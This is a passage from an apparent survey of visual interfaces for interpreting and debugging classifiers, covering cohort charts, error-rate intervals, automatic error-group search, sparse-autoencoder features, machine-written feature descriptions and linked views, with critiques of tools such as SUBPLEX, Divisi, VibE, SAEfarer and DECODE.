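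One case study used 6,600 credit applications with 37 features and a neural network that predicted acceptance or rejection. One cluster had no large feature contributions, and the finance expert using the tool removed it as noise. The remaining applicants fell into five clusters. In one, recent credit inquiries and past delinquencies mattered most. The main contributors in the other four were the age of the applicant's accounts, an external risk estimate, an unknown delinquency status, and a 30-day delinquency.

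Removing the first cluster seems hasty. With SHAP, small contributions may mean that an applicant scores close to the baseline. With LIME, they mean that small changes to the application barely move the score, which can also be true of applicants whom the classifier accepts or rejects with great confidence. In a later experiment, the expert added features filled with random numbers and retrained the network. The clusters without clear reasons had relatively long bars for these features, so the network may be least reliable for the applicants in them, which is another reason to keep such clusters.

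Chan and colleagues also interviewed five other data scientists for an hour each as the participants explored the credit data. The participants noticed surprisingly high contributions from features that the developers had scrambled. They suspected overfitting, leaked data or a faulty explanation method, so the clusters prompted useful questions. But most distrusted the scatterplot because they knew something about projections, and one found it unclear what the space meant. All five agreed that checking every feature in every cluster meant keeping too much in mind. The interviews didn't measure whether anyone understood the classifier better.

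The distrust was justified, because SUBPLEX draws the gaps between clusters wider than they are in the contributions. To make the clusters stand out, it first places a few reference points from each cluster and shrinks the distances within a cluster by 30%. It then positions the other cases around these points, giving 30% more weight to those from a case's own cluster. K-means also returns *k* clusters even when the data have none. The histograms can't show whether the clusters are real, because they will differ whenever k-means has split the cases by those same numbers. Better evidence would be a gap in the histogram of all cases together, or similar clusters from a second sample of the data.

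### Histograms, box plots, violins and dot plots

However the analyst forms a cohort, the interface has to show how scores, contributions or feature values vary within it. Four types of chart are common for this.

| Chart | Good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | The shape of a cohort with a few hundred cases or more | Peaks, if the bins are too wide |
| Box plot | Many cohorts or features in little space | Second peaks, gaps and the number of cases |
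| Violin plot | The shapes of several large cohorts side by side | How few cases lie behind a smooth curve |
| Dot plot | Cohorts small enough to show every case | How dense the data are, once dots overlap |

Bin width can hide real peaks in a histogram or create spurious ones. One of the classifiers that Alsallakh and colleagues used on the digits data scores each case by a vote among the five most similar training cases. Its scores gather near 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a histogram with narrow bins can have five separate peaks. With five wide bins, the gaps between the peaks would disappear. In a small cohort, very narrow bins turn nearly every case into a separate peak. An interface should let the analyst change the bin width and should use the same bins for all the cohorts in a comparison.

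A box plot reduces a cohort to its minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. A cohort with one clump of contributions near −0.20, another near +0.20, and single cases at −0.40 and +0.40 therefore has almost the same box plot as a cohort spread evenly from −0.40 to +0.40. The median is 0 in both, although the first cohort has no cases there.

Alsallakh and colleagues show feature distributions with two kinds of chart. Small box plots fit 15 to 20 features on one screen, and clicking on a feature opens a histogram. The tool also ranks features by how well they separate the cases in two cells of the matrix. One ranking compares the means with a *t*-test. Other measures compare whole distributions, because the feature that best separates two groups can have relatively close means, as happened in one of their examples.

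A violin plot is a smoothed histogram, mirrored around its axis. The amount of smoothing affects its shape much as bin width affects a histogram's, but users rarely see it or get to change it. A violin drawn from eight cases looks as smooth as one drawn from 8,000. The curve can also extend beyond the smallest and largest contributions in the data. For a few dozen cases, a dot plot is better because it shows how many cases there are.

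When cohorts differ in size, the bars of a histogram can show either counts or shares of each cohort. With counts, a cohort of 50 cases is hard to see next to one of 5,000. With shares, as in SUBPLEX, both histograms have the same total area, but one case makes up 2% of the small cohort and 0.02% of the large one, so a bump in the small histogram may be only two cases. Shares are right for comparing shapes, and counts for finding where most of the errors are. Either way, the size of each cohort should be printed beside the chart.

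Unusual layouts can also be hard to understand. Alsallakh and colleagues arranged their histograms around a ring, with a section for each class. About 30 minutes into their presentation of the findings, one expert asked what the histograms meant.

### How uncertain an error rate is in a small cohort

Suppose a classifier gets 4 out of 20 cases in a cohort wrong. The observed error rate is 20%, but the underlying rate could be much lower or higher. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives this 95% interval for an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

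[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors | Cases | Observed error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 40 | 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 20% | 18% to 22% |

With 20 cases, the interval is wide enough to include both a good classifier and one that is wrong almost half the time. If the error rate were 10% for everyone, about 13% of randomly chosen groups of 20 would still contain four or more errors. Even a cohort of 20 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 16%.

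*VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding errors in models that work with images, displays intervals like these. It overlays histograms of a performance measure for the chosen cohorts and shows each cohort's mean with a 95% interval. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new cohorts of the same size from the original, allowing cases to repeat, and calculating each new cohort's mean. The middle 95% of those means form the interval.

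Bootstrapping is reasonable for a continuous measure in a decent-sized cohort, but it is a poor choice for error rates in small cohorts. If all 20 cases in a cohort are classified correctly, every resampled cohort also has no errors, so the interval for the error rate contains only 0%.

VibE can also display a sentence saying whether two cohorts differ significantly, based on whether their intervals overlap. That test is too strict. For example, two independent means that are 3 units apart, each with a standard error of 1, have overlapping intervals, yet a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03. An interval for the difference would be more useful.

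### Automatic search for cohorts with many errors

One hundred yes-or-no features allow over 1.3 million rules with up to three conditions. Sivaraman and colleagues shorten the search by drawing a random sample of cases, 100 by default, and testing only rules that fit at least one of them. For each sampled case, Divisi scores all the rules with one condition, extends the best 50 by a second condition, and then does the same for a third. It drops groups that contain less than 1% of the data.

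This shortcut works well for large groups. A group with 5% of all cases has only a 0.6% chance of containing none of the 100 sampled cases, but for a group with 1% that chance is 37%. An analyst who cares about small groups should therefore raise the sample size or, as Divisi allows, sample only from the errors.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Divisi on census data like Patel's, with a classifier that was wrong for 11.6% of people. The first group on the list was married people with no capital gains or losses. They made up 38% of the data and had an error rate of 25.3%, so they accounted for roughly four-fifths of all the errors. The analyst can also rank groups by their share of all errors, by size or by the simplicity of the rule.

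Some conditions in a rule may add little. In a dataset of prompts for language models, Divisi found that when prompts contained words about both law enforcement and laws, both answers were unsafe in 84% of cases. Switching off one condition at a time showed that the rate was 80% with the enforcement words alone and only 52% with the words about laws alone. A search this wide will also find some groups by chance, so Divisi searches for groups in one part of the data and displays their error rates from another.

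Thirteen data scientists used Divisi for about an hour each, thinking aloud, on survey data from about 130,000 airline passengers. In one task they looked for groups in which a classifier of passenger satisfaction did worse than its overall error rate of 4.8%. Eight pointed to customers outside the airline's loyalty program and seven to passengers who had given several neutral ratings. Five wondered whether features had appeared by chance or through spurious correlations. The study had no comparison condition and didn't score the participants' conclusions, so it is evidence that people can find plausible groups this way, but not that the groups are right.

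In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked the conclusions people drew from groups of errors. They trained a model to recognize objects in photos, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photos in which it missed an object. Both algorithms take the model's errors into account when clustering images. A third condition showed random errors. Fifteen computer science students with machine-learning experience each saw 12 groups of 20 photos and described where they thought the model did badly.

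The researchers then collected up to 40 photos matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object overall.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photos matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
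| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching photos for the rest. With samples as small as 15 photos, some of the individual verdicts are probably wrong.

Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. When at least 15 of a group's 20 photos matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this comes from how the algorithms choose photos. For example, an algorithm might favor 20 photos of broccoli on pizza because the model missed the broccoli in all of them. Someone who sees only those photos could conclude that the model can't recognize broccoli on pizza, even if it does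 well on 200 others.

Participants also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. Such an interface should therefore let the analyst test a description on cases outside the group. Several participants asked for more photos than the 20 they had, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to see how good the description was.

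VibE offers this through a text search, which uses a model that matches words with images. In one session, an engineer used it to examine a model that draws boxes around objects in photos. The cluster with the worst results contained 109 photos, mostly of fruit at markets. The engineer searched the whole dataset for "fruit in market", and the results included 77 of the 109. The labels turned out to be inconsistent, with a box around each banana in some photos and around the whole bunch in others. Without those 77 photos, the cluster no longer differed significantly from the dataset as a whole, but the remaining 32 were too few to rule out a second problem.

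Yuan and colleagues report that the search handles negations like "not wearing hat" and numbers like "two bananas" poorly, and that a search for "makeup" in a set of celebrity portraits returned mostly women. In a study without a comparison condition, six engineers from one company tried VibE and dealt with such results by adjusting the search threshold and sorting the images by hand. This is worth doing before calculating an error rate from a search.

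## Choosing and showing single cases and text excerpts

A cohort can contain thousands of cases, and an analyst will probably read only a few. Epperson, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Texture*, watched ten people analyze text datasets they already knew from their own work. Eight looked at just a few examples, often the first rows of the file. Those rows may all come from one source or week, so they can be a poor guide to the rest.

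The ten people then tried the tool, also called Texture, on the same data. One participant, who had a sample of 15,000 Reddit posts, noticed while reading that one post kept coming up, and then saw in a projection that copies of it made up almost a third of the sample. Another found that about 30% of a set of training prompts shared the same opening and differed only at the end. Neither had known this. A second look at familiar data can turn up new things with any tool, but an interface can make duplicates hard to miss by merging identical texts and showing the number of copies.

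### Which cases to show

| Cases shown | Suits | False impression they can give |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest (largest contribution or activation) | Getting a first idea of what a feature stands for | The feature is more specific than it really is |
| Random | Seeing what is typical | Rare problems don't exist |
| Across the whole range | Checking whether a pattern holds at every strength | Strong cases are as common as weak ones |
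| Misclassified | Finding faults in the classifier or the labels | Whatever the errors have in common caused them |
| Near the threshold | Seeing what the classifier can't tell apart | The classifier is mostly guessing |
| Nearest case with another outcome | Seeing what might tip a decision | The most visible difference is the reason |

Random cases are a good default, but a sample of 20 will usually miss anything rare. If 1% of cases have some fault, the sample will include none of them 82% of the time.

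An interface can sample texts across a feature's whole range by dividing them into bands of strength or into groups of equal size. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 texts, with a strength below 2 in 900 of them, between 2 and 4 in 80, and above 4 in 20. Showing five texts from each of these bands gives the strongest 2% a third of the space on the screen. Splitting the texts into four groups of 250 avoids this, but then even the top group consists mostly of texts with a strength below 2. Either method works if the interface shows how many texts each band or group contains.

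Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, interviewed five developers of text classifiers, and all five wanted to see misclassified cases. These cases need to be compared with correctly classified ones. If 10 of 40 misclassified film reviews mention the soundtrack, this is a clue only if clearly fewer than a quarter of the correctly classified reviews mention it.

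Interviewees also suggested looking at cases near the boundary between two classes to make the classifier more robust. These cases make a classifier seem less accurate than it is overall. If its scores are accurate as probabilities, it will be wrong about half the time on cases that score 0.5, even if it is right 95% of the time overall.

The nearest case with another outcome depends on how the interface measures distance. Suppose a refused applicant has an income of $40,000 and three missed payments. Of two accepted applicants, A has an income of $40,500 and no missed payments, and B has $42,000 and three missed payments. On the raw numbers, A is much nearer, because a gap of $500 is smaller than one of $2,000 and the missed payments hardly count. If the interface instead divides each difference by the feature's typical spread, say $20,000 and one payment, A is 3.0 away and B only 0.1. Showing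 A suggests that missed payments decided the case, while showing B suggests that income did.

Tools usually measure the distance between texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar numbers. To find counterfeit books from the late 1600s, a humanities researcher in the Texture study searched for books with similar embeddings but different political affiliations, then read them to check.

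### SAEfarer's features for a news classifier

With tabular data, the analyst can usually sort cases by a feature that has a name, such as age. Text has no such features, and single words are often too narrow to be useful. SAEfarer gets its features from inside the classifier. Its main example is a version of BERT, a widely used language model, that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It works like this:

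1. The classifier splits an article into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At one chosen layer, it represents each token by 768 numbers.
2. The sparse autoencoder converts these into 6,144 numbers and sets all but 8 of them to zero. Each of the 6,144 positions is a feature, and its number is the feature's activation on that token.
3. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the 8 activations. Training makes the error as small as possible.
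4. SAEfarer runs a set of articles through both networks and records which tokens activate each feature.

With *x* for the original numbers and *f* for the activations, this is roughly

f = top-8(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where training adjusts the weights W and b to bring x̂ close to *x*. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. In the news classifier, one feature turned out to be active on the first number in a sports score, one on mentions of the Nintendo Wii or DS, and one on discussion of hostages.

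An analyst can't read through 6,144 features, so SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors, not by aggregate contribution. A feature counts as active in an article if at least one token activates it. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix from the articles in which that feature is active, and the analyst picks a predicted class and a true class to rank by. Either can also be "Any" (every class) or "Different" (every class except the one picked for the other).

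Suppose a feature is active in 200 articles. The classifier gets 4 World, 110 Business and 40 Sci/Tech articles right. It mislabels 30 Sci/Tech and 6 World articles as Business, and 10 Business articles as Sci/Tech.

| Predicted class | True class | Articles | Share used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Sci/Tech | 30 | 15% |
| Business | Any | 146 | 73% |
| Business | Different | 36 | 18% |
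| Any | Sci/Tech | 70 | 35% |
| Any | Different | 46 | 23% |

The last row is the error rate. The classifier got 30 of the 70 Sci/Tech articles wrong, or 43%, but the ranking uses 15% because every share is out of all 200 articles. This can hide a serious problem, since a feature active mostly in Business articles could rank low even if the classifier got every Sci/Tech article containing it wrong.

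Like small cohorts, features that are active in only a few articles can reach the top by luck. If a classifier were wrong 5% of the time and each of the 6,144 features were active in 20 random articles, about 100 features would have an error rate of 20% or more by chance. SAEfarer's table shows how often each feature is active, and an analyst should check that column before opening a feature.

The rankings show correlation, not cause, as *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges. A feature may be active in many misclassified articles even though the classifier's later layers don't use it. One test is to set the feature to zero, run the rest of the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. Ranking features by the size of this effect can also mislead, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features with large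 effects often depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Many of them mainly rebuild one dominant direction in the model's activity. So it's worth checking whether a second autoencoder, trained with another seed, learns the same feature.

Clicking on a feature opens a page with its confusion matrix, a plot and a list of excerpts. For the plot, SAEfarer takes the feature's highest activation in each article, bins the articles by this value, and averages the predicted probability of each class within each bin. Colors show the averages, and a histogram above them shows how many articles are in each bin. For a feature about sports statistics, the probability of Sports was high in every bin. A rise from left to right would have meant that the classifier was more confident in Sports when the feature was more active. SAEfarer can also color the matrix and the plot by the difference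 from the whole dataset, so analysts can tell whether a value is unusual or typical of all articles.

SAEfarer's developers tested it with five PhD students who worked on interpreting or explaining machine-learning models and already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each had a two-hour video call with a tutorial, practice questions and 30 minutes of exploring the news classifier, then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75, and their mean of 79 corresponds to "Good". This is encouraging for a research prototype, but the questionnaire measures ease of use, and nobody scored the students' conclusions about the classifier.

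Some of the students doubted the features, finding some with no clear meaning and others whose behavior they couldn't reproduce with their own text. One said the quality of its autoencoders would limit the tool. The developers suggest trying other autoencoder sizes and sparsity levels, using newer training methods, and leaving out the filler tokens that pad short articles to a standard length.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

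By default, SAEfarer lists the excerpts in which a feature is most active. For one feature, nearly all of these are about nuclear weapons. The excerpts with lower activations include troops going to Afghanistan, a threat from Pakistan and a prime minister returning to politics, so the feature seems to respond to international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest examples are all about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker ones include a probe on its way past Venus, Star Trek fans, and the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

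Weak activations tend to be noisier and less important, so it may be fair to give them less attention. But SAEfarer's rankings and confusion matrices count every activation equally, so an analyst may read six excerpts about nuclear weapons next to a matrix that mostly describes other articles. A slider that set the minimum activation for both the excerpts and the matrix would fix this mismatch.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the same problem with individual neurons in the model. A neuron, or a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They trace this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

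An analyst may also see a pattern where there is none. An interface could check for this by occasionally showing a random set of excerpts without labeling it as random. An analyst who finds a convincing theme in that set will be more careful with the next feature.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together, so their features may be less prone to this illusion, but SAEfarer's examples show that it still occurs. An interface should at least show strong, moderate and weak examples together and let the analyst switch to another dataset.

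In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of examples affects the interpretation of a feature. They had a language model describe more than 500 features from examples, then tested whether a second model could use each description to recognize texts that activate the feature. The test used 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

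Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts in which the feature was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Random examples led to descriptions that covered more cases but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. Examples spread evenly across the range of activation strengths could lead to descriptions too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest examples would not have revealed that the first kind of description misses weaker activations.

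### How much of the text to show

SAEfarer shows only the token with the highest activation and a few tokens on either side, and the students who tried it often asked to see the whole article. In some features with high error rates, the classifier's confusion looked reasonable to the students, but they couldn't tell from the excerpts whether the classifier or the label was wrong. For example, one excerpt about nuclear weapons contains the words "are using 'em as weapons". The classifier predicted World and the label is Business. The label is right if the article is about companies using patents as weapons, but the excerpt doesn't show whether it is.

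Even SAEfarer's developers may have misread an excerpt. One of the weaker examples for the Space Shuttle feature reads "like something from the uss enterprise", and in the caption they describe the USS Enterprise as an aircraft carrier. The article is labeled Sci/Tech, and the classifier also predicted Sci/Tech, so the excerpt seems at least as likely to refer to the starship from Star Trek. Opening the full article, which takes one click, would probably show which ship is meant.

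Excerpts also leave out words that affect the activation. When someone tests an excerpt in SAEfarer's text box, the activations may not match those in the list, because the feature was responding partly to the rest of the article. An interface could run each excerpt on its own and show both numbers. If a feature had an activation of 4.0 in the article and 0.8 in the excerpt alone, the analyst would know that the excerpt left out text important to the activation.

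In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) measure more systematically how much context matters, by giving a language model more and more of the preceding text and tracking how its predictions change. The interface could use the same idea to set the length of an excerpt. It would start with the active token, add words on both sides, and stop when the activation came close to its value in the full text. This takes extra computation, but only for the excerpts on the screen.

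A fixed length is simpler and often good enough. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens and found that small changes in length had little effect on their scores, but they expect their method to miss features that depend on longer passages. Texture displays the first five lines of each document, with a button for the whole text. This suits social media posts, but in a long document the relevant words may come much later. A good default would be an excerpt centered on the relevant words, with the predicted and true classes beside it and the full text one click away.

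### Highlighting words

Highlighting helps the analyst find the relevant words, but its meaning can differ between tools. In Texture, highlighted words match a filter, and the tool stores their exact positions so that a filter for "won" doesn't highlight part of "wonderful". In SAEfarer, the colored line under a token shows how active one feature is there. The feature can be strongly active even if it has no effect on the prediction.

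DeepNLPVis, the tool that Li and colleagues built in 2022, shows how much each word matters to the prediction. It draws each word as a line that runs through the layers of the classifier. A wider line means a larger contribution, and the color shows which of two classes the word favors. To calculate this, DeepNLPVis adds random noise to the classifier's internal representation of word *i* and measures the average change in the score:

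Δsᵢ = average of (score with noise − original score) / standard deviation of the score

The size of Δsᵢ sets the width of the line, and its sign sets the color. If hiding a word raises the score for one class, the word was counting towards the other. Words with a change of less than 0.02 in either direction are gray by default. One Business article began "Google IPO faces Playboy slip-up". The classifier put it in Sci/Tech because it treated "Google" as a technology word, although "IPO" was next to it.

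Coloring individual words can hide how they affect each other. In a review saying that a film "wasn't a good movie", "good" starts out positive and turns negative at the sixth layer, where it takes in information from "n't". DeepNLPVis draws a curve between the two words to show this. An interface that only colored the final text would mark "good" as negative, and the analyst might mistake this for a classifier error.

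One of the five developers used DeepNLPVis on a BERT classifier of film reviews and noticed that "dvd" counted strongly as negative. The word occurred in 39 negative and 14 positive training examples, so the classifier had apparently learned a shortcut. The developer also opened the examples containing "superficial" and found that "a superficial way" had a positive label while "the superficial way" had a negative one. An overview could have flagged both words, but finding the conflicting labels required reading the cases.

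The developer corrected two labels and deleted two words, including "dvd", from the training examples. After retraining, the classifier correctly labeled eight examples it had previously misclassified. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the eight came from the training data. Deleting "dvd" also seems a crude fix, since new reviews will still contain the word. Adding positive reviews that mention DVDs would probably help more. The classifier's accuracy on separate test data later rose from 93.23% to 93.92%, but by then the developer had also added a new module to its last four layers.

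### Automatic descriptions of features

Reading excerpts for thousands of features takes too long, so many tools have a language model write a short description of each one. Another language model then scores the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built an interface for checking the results. It shows 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range, along with descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description. The analyst puts each feature into one of five categories:

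- **Well-explained:** the descriptions match the pattern in the examples.
- **Missed syntax:** the descriptions leave out a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** the descriptions leave out a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no common pattern, so no description could be right.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

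The categories are useful because they separate problems that need different fixes. Better instructions to the language model may fix missed syntax or context, but noisy features and incoherent splits require a better autoencoder.

People can't see incoherent splitting when they look at one feature at a time. In one case, a feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The description of each feature was accurate, and an expert noticed the gap only by reading the two sets of examples side by side. Examples of where a feature is active can't reveal such gaps, so the interface also has to show texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

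Three experts each spent about two hours using DECODE on 16,384 features of a language model. They gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. This put 45% to 51% of the features in the well-explained category and 43% to 46% in the noisy one. These figures are rough, because the extended labels did poorly on a reference set of 233 features made by an author and a language model, with F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29 out of 1. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference set contained many hard cases, so the extended labels may be better on other features.

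Automatic scoring accepted far too many noisy features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed thresholds on the scores, the system recognized only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The experts recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features in their sessions. But they also recognized fewer of the well-explained features, 55% to 75%, compared with 84% for the thresholds.

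The scores also depend on which examples the language models see. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with different random examples from the same collection of texts. For three of the four kinds of score they tested, the ten best features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another no more than they would by chance. The average score and the wording of the descriptions can both stay stable while this happens, so checking them may not reveal the problem. They recommend repeating the draw and checking that the overlap between the top features is at least twice what chance would give. When an interface lets people sort features by a score from a single run, the resulting order can be close to random.

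Scores are good enough to help decide which features to read first, but not which descriptions to believe. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted 700 excerpts. The score that agreed best with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, tests whether a description helps to identify the active tokens.

A description can also influence how people read the examples. One DECODE expert read the machine-written phrases before the examples. For one feature, the expert rejected the phrase "missing" after finding few matches, then reversed the decision on noticing that the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This happened with three features, but never with the two experts who read the examples first. Three people are too few to prove that the order matters, but Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend showing the evidence first. DECODE's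 own opening screen, however, places the highest-scoring description above the examples. An interface could hide the description until the analyst has typed a guess.

### Testing a guess on new text

The quickest way to check a guess about a feature, whether it comes from the analyst or a language model, is to type in some text and see if the feature activates. SAEfarer has a box for this under its excerpts, and one of the DECODE experts asked for the same thing because a fixed set of examples couldn't answer every question. For the Space Shuttle feature, an analyst might try a sentence about an airport shuttle bus and one about a rocket launch that doesn't contain the word "shuttle". If the first activates the feature and the second doesn't, the feature probably responds more to the word than to the topic of space.

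These tests work best when the analyst makes a small change to a complete text from the data. An analyst who suspects that "dvd" makes the classifier rate a review as negative can replace it with "film", leave everything else alone and compare the scores. A made-up short sentence may lack the context the feature depends on, which is one reason the students had trouble reproducing what they saw in the excerpts. An edited text can also be unlike anything the classifier learned from, so an odd result may be weak evidence about real cases.

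It helps to write down the expected result before running the test, since almost any outcome can seem reasonable afterwards. The interface could list these predictions alongside the results. After about ten tests, the analyst would have a fair idea of whether the guess was any good, and anyone who opened the feature later could see the list too.

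## Linking the levels so that an analyst can move from summary to case

The developer who noticed "dvd" in a film review next had to find out how many other reviews contained the word. An analyst who starts from a long bar in an overview has to do the reverse and find the cases behind it. Linked views make both tasks quick, because selecting something in one chart highlights the same cases in the other charts or filters out the rest.

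### Keeping track of a selection

Suppose again that a feature is active in 200 news articles, 70 of them are Sci/Tech, and the classifier labeled 30 of these 70 as Business. Clicking on the 30 in the confusion matrix should reduce the list of excerpts to those 30, so that the analyst doesn't have to search for them among 200. A histogram of scores should instead keep all 200 articles and shade the 30, so that the analyst can see how they differ from the 40 Sci/Tech articles that the classifier got right.

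Links should also lead upwards, from a case to its group. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, describes a film browser in which users could select the director's name in a film's details to see only that director's films. Similarly, clicking on "dvd" in a review could bring up the other reviews that contain that word.

An interface can store a selection either as a list of cases or as a rule, such as "scores between 0.4 and 0.6". Heer and Shneiderman, in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, consider rules more powerful because analysts can apply them to new data or to a different chart. But retraining the classifier changes the scores, so this rule will then select different people. To check whether retraining helped the people it was meant to help, an analyst needs the original list, so it's worth offering both.

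After three or four selections, an analyst can easily forget which cases are still on the screen. An error rate of 40% would be alarming for all loan applicants but unremarkable for those with scores close to the threshold, so an analyst who has forgotten filtering for those scores will draw the wrong conclusion. The usual remedy is a filter history, a visible list of the filters in the order the analyst applied them, with the number of cases left after each one and a way to go back. Shneiderman complained that most prototypes lacked any kind of history. He recommended copying document search systems, which kept past searches so that people could combine or refine them.

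Each class should keep its color in every chart and after every filter. Charting software often assigns colors by position, so hiding the World class may give Sports the color that World had. Every percentage should appear with the number of cases behind it, because a filter can shrink a group from 2,000 cases to 20 without changing the length of its bar.

All of this has to happen quickly. Shneiderman aimed to update the display within a tenth of a second, even with tens of thousands of items. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, note that standard analyses such as clustering can take hours, so an interface has to run them in the background or use rougher results. They also want analysts to be able to edit and annotate the history, which would help colleagues check the work.

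### Where to start looking

Shneiderman's paper is best known for a rule about the order of these steps: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He repeated it ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. In an interface for a classifier, the overview would be the confusion matrix and the ranking of features, the filters would produce a cohort, and the details would be single cases. This order suits an analyst who doesn't yet know what is wrong, because the overview shows how big a problem is before the analyst spends time on it.

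Keim, Mansmann and colleagues, in *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, thought that many datasets had become too large and complex for analysts to start by plotting the raw data. They recommended "Analyse First - Show the Important - Zoom, Filter and Analyse Further - Details on Demand". In network security, for example, drawing the raw traffic rarely reveals anything, so the software should first look for changes and possible intrusions and then display those. The analyst then picks out a small suspicious subset and analyzes it more carefully.

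Interfaces for interpreting classifiers nearly always run an algorithm first, because they have no contributions to show until it has calculated them. The drawback is that the algorithm also determines which features count as important. For example, an overview ranked by mean absolute contribution can rank a rare feature low even if it is decisive in the cases where it occurs.

Other people already know which case they care about. *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (van Ham and Perer, 2009) gives the example of a fraud investigator who wants to understand the connections of one bank account, not the overall structure of the network. The paper also argues that overviews can be impractical, because some datasets are too large to send to the user's computer and privacy rules may prevent even the designers from seeing all the data.

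Their own system held more than 300,000 US court decisions with 3.3 million citations between them. A lawyer searches for a decision, and the system displays a small network of related ones around it. To choose these, it gives every decision *x* an interest score that depends on the chosen decision *y* and the search terms *z*:

interest(x | y, z) = general importance of x + match between x and z + closeness of x to y

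Starting from the chosen decision, the system repeatedly adds the neighbor with the highest score until the network reaches a size limit. This could miss an important decision that lies behind a low-scoring one, so each decision's score also includes part of its neighbors' scores. The lawyer can click on any decision to see more of the network around it.

The same idea could help a bank employee answer a refused applicant's complaint. The "neighbors" would be applicants with similar contributions, and misclassified applicants could get a higher general importance. XplainAct's map, where users pick a county they know, is a simpler way to start from a case. Users who start this way don't know at first whether their case is typical, so the interface should show early how many others resemble it.

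None of these rules came with much evidence. In *Beyond Guidelines* (2005), Craft and Cairns found at least 52 works citing Shneiderman's paper. In 34 of them, researchers presented a new visualization system. They mostly used the rule to justify their design and rarely explained why they had chosen the rule or how they had applied it. Craft and Cairns found no obvious study testing the rule. Shneiderman had called his ideas "descriptive and explanatory", but many designers treated them as instructions.

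Craft and Cairns accept that the rule works for most designers, but it is a summary of experience, and nobody had established when a different order would be better. Researchers studying explanations have had few chances to find out. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 publications with user studies and classed only 4 of the interfaces as hierarchical. They classed 26 as sequential, and 22 of those were static. Designers don't need to choose one starting point anyway, because a search box next to the overview lets analysts start with either the summary or a case.

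### Explaining a prediction by removing features

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) give a detailed example of a drill-down in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*. They spent a year working with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at the NYU Langone Medical Center. When the emergency department there decided to admit a patient, preparing a bed elsewhere in the hospital took about two hours while the patient occupied an emergency bed. A classifier that predicted admissions early would let staff start preparing the bed sooner.

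The earliest useful information was the medication that the emergency doctor ordered. The team had records showing which of 398 medications doctors ordered for each of 5,980 patients. They trained several classifiers on 1,196 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,784, of whom the hospital had admitted 27%. A neural network did best, with a test AUC of 0.80, followed by logistic regression and a random forest at 0.79. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing gives 0.5.

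To explain the predictions, Krause and colleagues adapted a method by Martens and Provost that doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier:

1. Take a patient's list of medications and find the one whose removal changes the score most.
2. Remove it, and repeat until the predicted class flips.
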